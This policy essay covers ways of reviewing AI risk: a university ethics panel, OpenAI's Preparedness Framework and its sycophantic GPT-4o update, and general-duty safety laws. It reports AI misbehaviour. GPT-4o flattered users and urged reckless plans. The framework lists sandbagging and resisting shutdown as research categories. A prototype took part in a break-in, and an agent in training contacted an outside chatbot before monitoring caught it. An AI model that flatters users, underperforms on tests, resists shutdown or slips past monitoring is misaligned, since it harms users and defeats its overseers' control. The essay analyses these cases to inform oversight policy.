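Interviews with 16 researchers suggest a smaller effect. Only four could name a specific change they had made. One of them, who was studying well-being in buildings, made privacy the project's leading question. Another six were at an early stage and expected the review to influence their work later. Five thought it had changed nothing, and the last had already collected the data that concerned the panel.

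Some researchers also wanted more help because they could list possible harms but did not know how serious each one was, or whether the benefits outweighed it. One engineer described answering the panel's last questions as "busy work" and could not see how the process differed from an IRB's. Most interviewees thought the ESR should be able to reject an especially unethical proposal, but several wanted rejection to be a last resort.

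These results come from volunteers at one university, some of whom had applied for the grants because of the review. Nobody had measured the volunteers' thinking about ethics before the review. The people who ran the ESR also wrote the study, though they brought in outsiders to conduct the interviews. Researchers may be right that the review changed their designs, but those changes may not have made anyone safer. To find out whether the ESR prevents harm, someone would have to follow similar projects with and without a review until people were using the results.

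### Lessons for other funders

By November 2024, the ESR had reviewed over 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million in research funds, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Bias came up in 80% of the institute's projects, deliberate misuse in 61%, and worsening inequality in 60%. These percentages measure how often people identified each risk, not how often the harm occurred.

The organizers had learned to ask applicants specific questions, such as whose interests the project excludes and what could go wrong if the model malfunctions. They had also found it more useful to ask how a technology would work in a particular setting than to judge the technology alone. For example, a program that diagnoses cancer could help a hospital treat patients or help an insurer refuse their claims.

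In one case, researchers wanted to build a program to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While writing their statement, they realized that someone could use it to design poisons. They promised to publicize the program's proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel urged them to do more. The researchers consulted federal officials, companies and other scientists, concluded that existing guidance was inadequate and returned to the ESR for help. The ESR then developed a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine.

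The Stanford group described this experience in a letter to the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major public funder of American research. Congress had directed the NSF to consider ethical, social, safety and security issues when reviewing grant proposals, and in 2024 the agency asked for advice on how to do it, according to *Contemporary Concerns* (2024), a post from UIDP, a network of universities and companies.

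Applicants to the NSF already must describe how their work could benefit society. Stanford HAI suggested that they also describe how it could do harm, and that the agency add one or two suitable experts to its existing panels, which might take less time than creating a separate review. A public funder that followed this advice could consider the harms that an IRB must ignore, without any change to the long-range rule. But it would have no influence over AI research that companies fund themselves, including the development of the most powerful models.

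## Safety teams inside AI companies

The people who check a new AI model before release usually work for the company that developed it. Many of them apply a framework that lists the dangers serious enough to stop a release. If they find a problem outside the framework, they can raise it, but the release will go ahead unless someone in charge decides otherwise. In April 2025, ten days after revising its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, although some of the company's testers had sensed that something was wrong.

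### Five criteria for a tracked risk

The strictest rules in OpenAI's 2025 framework apply only to Tracked Categories of capability. A capability belongs in one only if the risk it creates meets all five criteria. The table applies these criteria to a model that could help a terrorist make a deadly virus, a risk OpenAI tracks, and to a chatbot that flatters people into bad decisions. The answers in the last column are illustrative.

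| Criterion | What it requires | Help with making a virus | A flattering chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can trace how frontier AI would lead to severe harm | Yes | Doubtful |
| Measurable | Tests can closely track the potential for that harm | Yes | Partly, since flattery is easier to measure than its effects |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Yes | Doubtful |
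| Net new | Nobody could do it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Yes | Probably |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly put it right | Yes | Probably not |

The last criterion excludes many of the harms that chatbots cause. For example, a widower who stops seeing his friends loses them over months, which gives the company time to change the model. The severity criterion would also exclude a single incident that killed 900 people, because that toll falls short of "thousands", although it is about 18 times the threshold in California's frontier AI law.

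OpenAI set a high threshold for what its framework covers so that the worst risks would get the attention they deserve, and it says its other safety work deals with lesser harms. This narrow scope is therefore a problem only if that other work is weaker, as it was in April 2025.

### What the framework requires

The three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds: "High" if a model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and "Critical" if it could open an unprecedented route. OpenAI may not release a High model until it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For a Critical model, it must have the safeguards in place during development.

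The framework also lists five Research Categories:

- long-range autonomy, or carrying out a long series of actions without human direction;
- sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly in tests;
- autonomous replication and adaptation, which includes resisting shutdown;
- undermining safeguards;
- nuclear and radiological capabilities.

OpenAI promises to study these categories, improve how it measures them and publish summaries where it can. A worrying result may lead to stronger safeguards, especially if the model is already rated High in a Tracked Category, but the categories under study have no thresholds of their own that would delay a release.

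The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. Company leaders can accept or reject its advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions. If staff are unsure whether the framework covers a model, and so whether the advisory group should review it, the group itself has the final say.

One clause in OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing this, judge that the overall risk will not meaningfully increase, and stay more protective than the rival. Competitors can therefore affect how much protection the framework requires, even in the categories it tracks most closely.

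### Why persuasion left the list

OpenAI removed persuasion from the list because the risks did not fit the criteria, including the definition of severe harm, and because many of them needed society-wide solutions. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company handles these risks through other measures, including limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, investigations of influence operations, and the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave.

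This reasoning is partly convincing. A test before release can show that a model writes persuasive messages, but not that someone will later post them from 10,000 fake accounts. Investigators have a better chance of finding the accounts once they exist. But the move had a drawback, because OpenAI's account of the replacement policies mentions no level of persuasiveness at which the company must delay a release. The staff who investigate misuse can ban a customer, but a ban does little about a model that is too persuasive with everyone.

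In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific dangers that someone has already named and can measure. He wants companies to treat unknown dangers as a category too. The original framework of December 2023 included a process for identifying unknown risks, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The 2025 version allows OpenAI to add a category when it learns something significant, but the strict rules do not apply to a new danger until OpenAI does so.

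OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons supports part of this objection. Nuclear capabilities could contribute to enormous harm, but the company moved them from its Tracked Categories to its Research Categories, partly because it could not test them properly when nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. OpenAI also argued that fissile material is hard to get, and it still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests.

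Mowshowitz's alternative would be hard to put into practice. A team can test whether a model gives useful advice about viruses, but it cannot write a test for a danger nobody has imagined. It could set aside time for open-ended testing and allow an unexplained result to delay a release, but someone would then have to decide which odd results were serious enough to justify a delay.

Mowshowitz also regretted the loss of the "Low" and "Medium" ratings, which he thought helped people compare models. OpenAI had already said in the framework that these ratings played no part in how it ran the process. Mowshowitz accepts that everyone had agreed to releasing Medium models, so a Medium rating for persuasion would not have blocked a model's release under the old rules.

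### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind most ChatGPT conversations at the time. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this version passed the company's checks.

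Before releasing a model, OpenAI ran automated tests of its personality and of skills such as math and coding. Experienced staff also talked to the model, which the company called "vibe checks". The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly covered harm a malicious user might do, such as building a weapon. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions, including ones about suicide and health. It had tests for deception and hallucination (making things up), but used them more to track progress than to stop a launch. Finally, a small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions.

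None of OpenAI's release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the Model Spec explicitly discouraged the behavior. Researchers at the company were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but this work was not yet part of the release process.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably made the problem worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

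Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. Others were more concerned about changes in its tone and style, and OpenAI had not specifically asked the testers to look for sycophancy. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions, even though the automated tests generally looked good and users liked the new version. It released the update and later described this as "the wrong call".

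By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday, it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

### The missing test and the decision to release

Nothing in OpenAI's account supports blaming the removal of persuasion from the framework, which happened only ten days earlier. A model can flatter a user without changing her opinion about anything. The old framework also allowed the release of models with a Medium rating. The new framework covered a routine update to an existing model only if the update had a plausible chance of reaching a new capability threshold, which a change of personality would not normally have.

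The list of evaluations that could block a release was partly to blame. It mostly covered deliberate misuse, but this update could hurt ordinary users who wanted advice. Because no test measured sycophancy, the testers had only their impressions to weigh against good test results. Their concerns would have been much harder to dismiss if a test had shown, for example, that the new version praised reckless plans twice as often as the old one.

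But OpenAI was free to withhold the update, and nobody told the testers that their concern fell outside the rules. The company considered withholding it but chose to trust its users' reactions instead.

Those reactions were poor evidence about this fault. Suppose OpenAI compared the two versions in 10,000 conversations each. In 9,900 of them, people want help with things like recipes and spreadsheets, and 70% approve of the response whichever version they use. In the other 100, someone describes a reckless plan, such as giving up prescribed medication. The old version urges caution and 50 people approve, while the new one praises the plan and 80 approve. Total approvals rise from 6,980 to 7,010. The new version scores better because it gives worse advice to the people most at risk. OpenAI had also used approval to train the model, so it was partly testing the update with the same kind of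 signal that had helped cause the problem.

The decision to trust user ratings was therefore the more direct cause. A more cautious decision would have stopped the update even without additional tests. More tests alone might not have stopped it, because someone would have had to think of testing for sycophancy, and the result would still have been weighed against the positive user ratings. The gap in testing still mattered because it made the wrong decision look reasonable at the time.

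This judgment relies only on OpenAI's own account, written a week after the release. A company may find it easier to admit to a missing test than to commercial pressure. OpenAI's admission that it overrode doubts among its own staff is more credible, since it had little to gain from inventing that.

### New grounds for blocking a release

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior, such as hallucination, deception, or faults in reliability or personality, as reasons to block a launch. It said it would act on indirect measurements or testers' impressions even when A/B tests looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to let some users volunteer to try certain models early.

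The promise to act on impressions is the more important change, because it applies to problems for which no test exists. It also gives testers a vaguer power, since "personality" could cover almost any complaint about a chatbot. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, and might release very few if any uneasy tester could stop one. But if management had to agree first, the testers would be in much the same position as before.

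In October 2025, about six months after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI announced that it was adding emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models. Testing for emotional reliance is especially relevant to companion chatbots, which few outside regulators can examine for this kind of harm. A company using such a test must still choose the level of reliance at which it will refuse to release a model, which is hard when nobody knows how much reliance is harmful.

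There is some evidence that OpenAI became more willing to act on problems its tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that could work on a task for a long time. Staff saw new kinds of failure that existing evaluations had not captured, so OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and improved its safeguards before restoring limited use. This was an easier decision than the one about GPT-4o, though, because OpenAI had much less to lose by withdrawing a model from some employees than by withholding a popular update from the public.

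### Manipulation in other frameworks

European rules have since led OpenAI to include manipulation in one of its documents again. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists the same four risks as the EU's Code of Practice, including harmful manipulation. The framework defines manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behavior, and its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. A chatbot that encourages a lonely man to depend on it might fit the definition, but it doesn't resemble any of the examples.

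The new category, manipulation, is also weaker than the others. The framework sets out three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, with examples of each, but none for manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The framework therefore lists the risk without a settled test that could stop a release.

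Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. It covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. The emphasis on misuse makes the threshold a poor fit for a chatbot that flatters people without anyone intending it to.

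Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026, concentrates on chemical and biological weapons, models that might act against people's wishes in high-stakes settings, and AI that greatly speeds up research. It does not name manipulation as a category. In a version from October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but said it did not yet understand them well enough to make commitments about them.

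| Framework | Is manipulation a named category? | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | No | Other company policies cover it |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Yes | Influence campaigns, with no capability tiers |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | Yes | Misuse that causes severe harm |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (2026) | No | Weapons, misaligned models and faster AI research |

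These differences are a weaker guide to what each company tests than the table might suggest. Anthropic's policy does not name manipulation, but the company publishes results on sycophancy when it releases new models and, as a signatory of the Code of Practice, must also assess harmful manipulation. Naming a category in the policy mainly affects whether a bad result triggers a commitment the company has already made publicly.

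### Models that nobody planned to release

Company frameworks can also exclude a danger because of when it appears. An early comparison of three companies' policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, found that they typically provided for evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment. But a policy may test a model at every stage and still postpone most of its safeguards until release. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model that reached the High threshold needed the following:

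| Tracked Category | During development | Before large-scale internal use | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Security controls | Nothing further listed | Safeguards against misuse |
| Cybersecurity | Security controls | Safeguards against the model's own misbehavior | Safeguards against misuse |
| AI self-improvement | Security controls | Nothing further listed | Nothing further listed |

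The framework covered important unreleased agents that only OpenAI's staff would use. It also let the company assess a model partway through development if its forecasts pointed to a severe risk, but this depended on the forecasts being good. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release. According to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, nobody was monitoring it because the company had underestimated what it could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

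The 2025 framework had another weakness at the Critical level. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI had not worked out what to do about Critical capabilities. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a model with such capabilities until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

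OpenAI did not make the update in time. On August 7, 2026, it determined that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, but continued smaller-scale training and some work on Astra under stricter security rules. Whether this satisfied the instruction to halt depends on whether those rules counted as the missing safeguards, and OpenAI made that judgment itself. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first.

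By then OpenAI had announced that it was rewriting the framework. It wrote on August 18 that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing one, and that it wanted to bring safeguards together across training and deployment. It told Axios that the changes were not simply a reaction to the break-in but part of a wider tightening as models became more capable. Both explanations are plausible, since Astra's test results would have revealed the gap at the Critical level even if no model had escaped.

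Later documents put more of the oversight at earlier stages. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI called safety cases a long-term aim and was still writing the framework that would make such practices official.

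Under the three-stage system that OpenAI described in November, a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. Each review examines the model and its safeguards, such as isolating the model from the internet or monitoring its actions. If the evidence is not good enough, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

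OpenAI now gives reasons for controlling research more tightly than a public product. A model in training has not finished its safety training or reviews. Researchers may also run it on a much larger scale than any customer could, and it may take huge numbers of actions without a person checking each one. Internal deployment brings different risks because the model can then access the internet, the company's source code and its employees' messages.

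OpenAI will investigate any failure of a safeguard, even if nobody was harmed. This policy is much broader than most of California's reporting rules. Any employee can propose that the company publish an incident, and the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement over whether to publish.

An incident on September 20 gave early evidence of how the wider oversight works. An agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours before staff stopped it. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. The monitoring covered the right stage and found the problem quickly, but the human response was slow.

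Wider oversight is expensive. In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered, and the new security rules had delayed research. A company under pressure from competitors will therefore have a reason to cut back on oversight. Outside evaluators may make that harder to do quietly. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI still decides whether to train or release a model.

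The law covers less of OpenAI's safety work than the company's own policies do. California law requires OpenAI to follow its Frontier Governance Framework, which applies to released models but covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. If OpenAI reduced its checks on internal models that the framework doesn't cover, it might break a promise without violating that law.

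## General duties and catch-all jurisdiction

A legislature can cover dangers without naming each one in advance. It can write a general duty that states an aim, such as keeping people reasonably safe, and applies to whatever threatens that aim. It can also create residual jurisdiction by giving a named body power over whatever no other body covers. Governments have used both methods for decades, mostly outside AI, so there is some record of how well they work.

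### British workplaces before 1974

Britain once protected workers with a separate law for each problem. Sirrs (2016), in *Risk, Responsibility and Robens*, counts five Acts for particular industries, further Acts for hazards such as radiation, and almost 500 detailed regulations. Parliament usually added to these laws after a disaster or scandal. The economist Sidney Webb complained in 1910 that each new statute "aimed at remedying a single ascertained evil".

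The Aberfan disaster showed how much such laws could miss. In October 1966 a heap of waste from a coal mine collapsed onto the Welsh village and killed 144 people, 116 of them schoolchildren. The law required frequent, recorded inspections of the underground workings but not of the waste heaps on the surface. Mine owners had to report accidents only if they affected employees. No miner was hurt, so the colliery manager had no duty to report the deaths.

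In 1970 the government asked Lord Robens to lead an inquiry into the whole system of workplace safety regulation. He had chaired the National Coal Board at the time of the Aberfan disaster, and one professor later called his appointment "beyond satire", according to *Reflections on Robens* (Ashton, 2022). His committee found nine main groups of statutes. In England, five government departments and seven inspectorates enforced them. A new regulation took five years on average to get from first draft to law, and one took fifteen.

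The committee also found that only one in six accidents reported under the Factories Act involved a breach of a specific regulation. A better list of regulations could not have prevented all the others, since many accidents were falls or dropped objects, which inspectors thought no law could prevent.

The employment secretary told Parliament that the Robens report recommended a single framework of law under one national authority (Hansard, 1972). The old laws left out some workers, including people who worked in schools and hospitals. The Robens report put the number left out at about five million, and Commercial Motor's *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974* (1975) told employers that about five million people had just come under such laws for the first time. Sirrs also gives a figure of eight million, almost a third of the workforce, and does not explain the difference.

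### The duty in the 1974 Act

Section 2 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". To guide employers, the section also lists matters such as safe machinery and training, but it introduces them with "include in particular" and states that they do not limit the general duty.

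Section 3 extends the duty to anyone else whom the employer's activities may affect. It made prisons responsible for the safety of prisoners, and factories responsible for the safety of their neighbors. According to Sirrs, the reform ultimately left out only domestic servants in private homes. Parliament later narrowed section 3 a little, so that since 2015 it has applied to self-employed people only if regulations name their kind of business.

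"Reasonably practicable" means weighing a risk against the time, trouble and expense of reducing it. In a criminal case, the prosecution need only prove that the employer exposed people to a risk, and an accident can itself be evidence of that. According to the law firm CMS, the House of Lords held in *R v Chargot* that the risk must be one a reasonable person would recognize and guard against. The employer must then prove that it could not reasonably have done more. This is a full burden of proof, so raising a doubt is not enough, according to guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator that Parliament created after the Robens report.

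The Act covers new hazards without amendment. Suppose a warehouse installs a program that sets each worker's pace, and back injuries double. No regulation mentions such programs. An inspector would have to show that the pace exposed workers to a real risk, and the company would have to show that it could not reasonably have slowed the pace. HSE considers that the Act applies to AI at work "regardless of the technology being used", and that employers must assess the risks of any AI that affects health and safety.

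Deaths at work have fallen a long way since the Act, but nobody can say how much of the fall it caused, because fatal accidents were already falling in the 1960s and whole industries have since disappeared. About 1,000 people a year were dying at work when Robens reported. HSE's *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026) puts the number at 495 in 1981, when comparable figures begin, and 126 in the year to March 2026. These figures exclude disease. HSE (2026) estimates that past exposure at work, mainly to chemicals and dust, still causes around 13,000 deaths a year from lung disease and cancer.

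There is better evidence that the Act widened what the authorities look at. The same statistics show that work-related accidents killed 104 members of the public in the latest year. Before the reform, the manager at Aberfan did not have to report any such deaths.

### The American general duty clause

The US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 also has a general duty, but it is narrower. Employers must keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" that cause death or serious physical harm, or are likely to. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) uses the clause only when none of its specific standards applies to the hazard, as OSHA (2003) explains. To prove a violation, it must show that:

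- the employer exposed its workers to a hazard;
- the employer or its industry recognized the hazard;
- the hazard was likely to cause death or serious harm;
- a feasible and effective way to reduce it existed.

OSHA must also show that the employer knew of the conditions, or could have known with reasonable diligence.

OSHA has used the clause to act on combustible dust and on diacetyl, a flavoring chemical, though it had no standard for either when Safety+Health published *The General Duty Clause*. But violations of the clause make up a small share of OSHA's citations, partly because the test is demanding, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA's General Duty Clause*.

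OSHA lost on the last part of the test in a dispute over letter carriers who fell ill on hot days in the summer of 2016. In *Secretary of Labor v. United States Postal Service*, the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears employers' appeals, agreed that the heat in four cities had been hazardous. One carrier had walked five miles with a thirty-pound satchel when the heat index was above 100°F. The commission still canceled all four citations because the government had not proved that a feasible and effective remedy existed. It decided a fifth case separately, with a different outcome. Under the British Act, the employer would have had to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

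The word "recognized" also limits the clause's use against new technology. If the pace-setting program were the first of its kind, the warehouse operator could argue that neither it nor its industry knew of the danger. The clause therefore works better for known hazards that no standard covers than for hazards nobody has noticed.

### Europe's product safety net

Since December 2024, the EU's General Product Safety Regulation has required companies to supply consumers only with safe products, meaning products that pose no more than minimal, acceptable risks in normal or foreseeable use. If another EU law sets safety requirements for a product, the Regulation covers only the risks that the other law does not. A recital to the AI Act describes the Regulation as a "safety net" for product-related AI systems that are not high-risk.

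It is less clear whether the Regulation covers software. It defines a product as any "item" that consumers are likely to use, without mentioning software. A talking toy with a chatbot inside is plainly an item, and anyone assessing its safety must consider its ability to learn and change. A companion app on a phone is a harder case. "Item" is a broad word, and the Regulation's recitals recognize that connected products can harm mental health. But EU legislators expressly included software when they rewrote product liability law in 2024, which suggests that they name software when they mean to cover it.

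The record so far mostly concerns physical goods. National authorities circulated more than 4,000 warnings about dangerous products in 2024, mostly under the directive that preceded the Regulation, and cosmetics and toys were the largest groups. A laboratory can test a face cream for a banned chemical in an afternoon, but it has no equivalent test for an app that may be making a user more unwell over several months.

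### Unfair practices and the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair business practices in most of the American economy. Since 1994, a practice has counted as unfair under the FTC's statute only if it passes a three-part test. The practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers must be unable to reasonably avoid the injury themselves, and benefits to consumers or to competition must not outweigh it. The test does not depend on the technology, so the FTC can apply it to a new hazard as soon as it can show the injury.

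The FTC used this power against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in December 2023. It alleged that the company's face-recognition system had wrongly matched customers to suspected shoplifters thousands of times, and that employees had followed, searched or publicly accused some of them. It also alleged that the errors were more common in Black and Asian neighborhoods. But it did not need to prove discrimination, because it argued that using such a system without reasonable precautions, such as testing its accuracy, was unfair. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but agreed not to use face recognition for surveillance for five years.

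In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test their companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers, and how they make money from users' attention. The FTC can demand such information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

Bringing a case over a companion chatbot would be harder. Under an FTC policy from 1980, emotional harm alone does not ordinarily make a practice unfair. The FTC could point to a physical injury if a teenager stopped eating on a chatbot's advice, but it might not have a case if a widower only lost touch with his friends. The FTC also has no power over banks or most nonprofits, and it usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice.

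The table applies the four laws to some hypothetical failures, including two that none of the five offices in the imaginary country could investigate.

| AI failure | British 1974 Act | US general duty clause | EU product safety | FTC unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warehouse program sets a pace that injures workers | Yes | Yes, if the industry recognized the hazard and a fix was feasible | No | Probably not |
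| A companion app encourages users to stop taking medication | Arguable | No | Only if an app is a product | Yes |
| A landlord's program turns away 300 tenants at random | No | No | No | Arguable |
| An unreleased model cancels 400 clinic appointments | Arguable | No | No | Arguable |

Each law's general duty still protects only certain people from certain harms. Health and safety law does not cover the loss of a flat, and a duty to protect employees does not extend to a patient who doesn't work for the AI company. The "arguable" entries in the British column rely on the wide wording of section 3, and the argument would be much weaker against a company that did all its work abroad.

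### A catch-all power that fell out of use

The US Financial Stability Oversight Council has residual jurisdiction over financial companies. Congress created it in 2010, after the government had to rescue the insurance group AIG, whose riskiest trades had largely escaped insurance regulators. The council brings together the heads of the main financial agencies and can place a company that is not a bank under Federal Reserve supervision by a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury secretary. It can do so only if the company is mainly financial and its distress or activities could threaten the country's financial stability.

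The council used the power on four companies, designating AIG, GE Capital and Prudential Financial in 2013 and the insurer MetLife in 2014. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge canceled its designation. She ruled that the council had failed to assess how likely MetLife was to get into financial trouble, although it had said in its own guidance that it would. She also ruled that the council had wrongly refused to consider what designation would cost the company. The government appealed but dropped the appeal in 2018.

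The council released the other three itself. It released GE Capital in June 2016, after the company had sold much of its business. That may count as a success, since the company had become less dangerous, though its parent also had commercial reasons to shrink it. The council released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, which left no company under the power.

In 2019 the council adopted guidance that made designation harder by requiring it to weigh costs and the likelihood of distress first. In 2023, under a different administration, it dropped those requirements, but it designated no companies before that administration left office in January 2025. Congress did not change the test for designation during this period. Residual jurisdiction allows a body to act but gives it no incentive to do so. A designation singles out one company, which will probably sue, while officials who decline to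 designate it are unlikely to be blamed unless it collapses.

### Objections to broad mandates

A general duty is vague, so it gives people less notice of what the law requires than a specific rule does, as Kaplow's analysis of standards predicts. In a case about a roofing worker who suffered a fatal heat stroke on his first day, the review commission complained that OSHA's general duty clause had become a "gotcha" and "catch all" that left employers confused, according to the National Law Review. In the Postal Service case, one commissioner said that excessive heat in Maine might not be excessive in Texas.

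The best-known ruling on this point is *LabMD v. FTC* (2018). An employee of LabMD, a medical laboratory, had installed file-sharing software that exposed the records of about 9,300 patients. The FTC found the lab's poor security unfair and ordered it to set up a "reasonably designed" security program. A federal appeals court threw out the order as unenforceable because it did not identify what the company had to do or stop doing. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that careless security could be an unfair practice, so the ruling left the general duty in place. The FTC has since written more specific orders.

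Regulators can also give notice before they punish. In the letter carriers' case, the review commission rejected the Postal Service's complaint about notice because the government had described the temperatures, distances and loads in detail. HSE plans to publish guidance on how its general duties apply to AI. Such notice answers most of the objection when officials already understand the hazard. For a new hazard, it would be fairer to order a company to fix the problem first and fine it only if it refused.

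**Narrower readings by the courts.** The U.S. Supreme Court has already used the major questions doctrine against OSHA, blocking in January 2022 its requirement that large employers have their workers vaccinated or tested for Covid-19. OSHA has since applied similar reasoning to its own general duty clause. In 2014 an appeals court upheld OSHA's use of the clause against SeaWorld for letting trainers perform in close contact with killer whales. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, dissented. In *Occupational Safety and Health Standards; Interpretation of the General Duty Clause* (2025), OSHA proposed to adopt his view and stop using the clause against dangers that are inseparable from a performance or profession.

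OSHA estimated that the change would affect only about 1,500 employees, but Morgan Lewis' *OSHA's Aggressive Deregulatory Efforts Begin* (2025) warns that the reasoning behind it could extend to any job with inherent risks. An AI company might then argue that letting powerful models act on their own is an inseparable part of research.

The vaccine rule, though, applied to tens of millions of workers, while a citation concerns one employer and one danger. A broad mandate should therefore be safer in court when officials use it case by case than when they use it to write rules for the whole economy. Congress can also state plainly that a duty covers AI, but neither precaution helps if the agency chooses to use its authority less.

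An office that may look at everything can end up doing none of it well, so HSE ranks its work. In its policy on *Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974*, HSE tells inspectors to give less priority to harms to the public outside main areas such as construction and the nuclear industry. It also tries to agree with other regulators on who should lead an investigation, considering which has the better powers and expertise.

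Under the policy, inspectors should consider investigating if the risk is high or the interests of justice require it. HSE can also change its priorities without waiting for Parliament, which Ofcom could not do for standalone Grok. Even so, someone whose complaint is a low priority may feel as if they have no regulator.

**Political misuse.** Officials can use broadly worded powers against companies they dislike or to help ones they favor. In 2024 the FTC used its power over unfair practices against Rytr, whose AI tool could write detailed but false customer reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership but the same statute, it canceled the order, partly because it considered the order a burden on AI innovation. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked an FTC demand for documents from Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, after finding that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's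 reporting.

The Media Matters ruling shows that courts can restrain an agency that abuses a broad power, and legislators can too. In the late 1970s the FTC proposed to restrict television advertising to children as unfair, and Congress stopped it in 1980. The three-part test that Congress later wrote into the statute also makes a purely political case harder to defend. These checks are good at stopping an agency that does too much, but they do very little about one that drops a case for political reasons. A closed list would not help with that either.

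Once a general duty exists, legislators and regulators may stop writing specific rules. British unions feared this in the 1970s. In its evidence to Robens, the Trades Union Congress rejected replacing specific legal requirements with "a general duty of care". American heat policy suggests the fear was reasonable. OSHA was citing employers for heat under the general duty clause by 2016, but its proposed heat standard was still unfinished in October 2026, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *The Heat Stress Standard and the Employer's Decision Dilemma* (2026). Meanwhile, OSHA has extended its special program of heat inspections through 2031, as Occupational Health & Safety reported in June.

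Robens proposed putting detailed regulations and codes of practice underneath the general duty, with stricter rules for sites that could cause a catastrophe. On that model, the general duty covers a hazard while officials learn about it, and a specific rule takes over once the same problem keeps coming back. But the specific rule does not follow automatically. Letter carriers were falling ill from heat in 2016, and ten years later employers still had no federal standard for the temperature at which to act.

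## Drafting a mandate that can see more than it can punish

Most objections to a broad mandate concern what an agency can do to a company. A fine is unfair if nobody could have known what the law required. A company has much less to complain about if investigators only ask for its records and publish an account of what went wrong. A legislature can therefore give an office broad power to demand information and investigate, but much narrower power to issue orders and fines.

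Some laws already let agencies investigate more than they can punish. The FTC could question seven companies about companion chatbots without accusing any of them, and European authorities can evaluate some AI systems that they probably cannot order anyone to change. The best-known model is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but cannot punish anyone.

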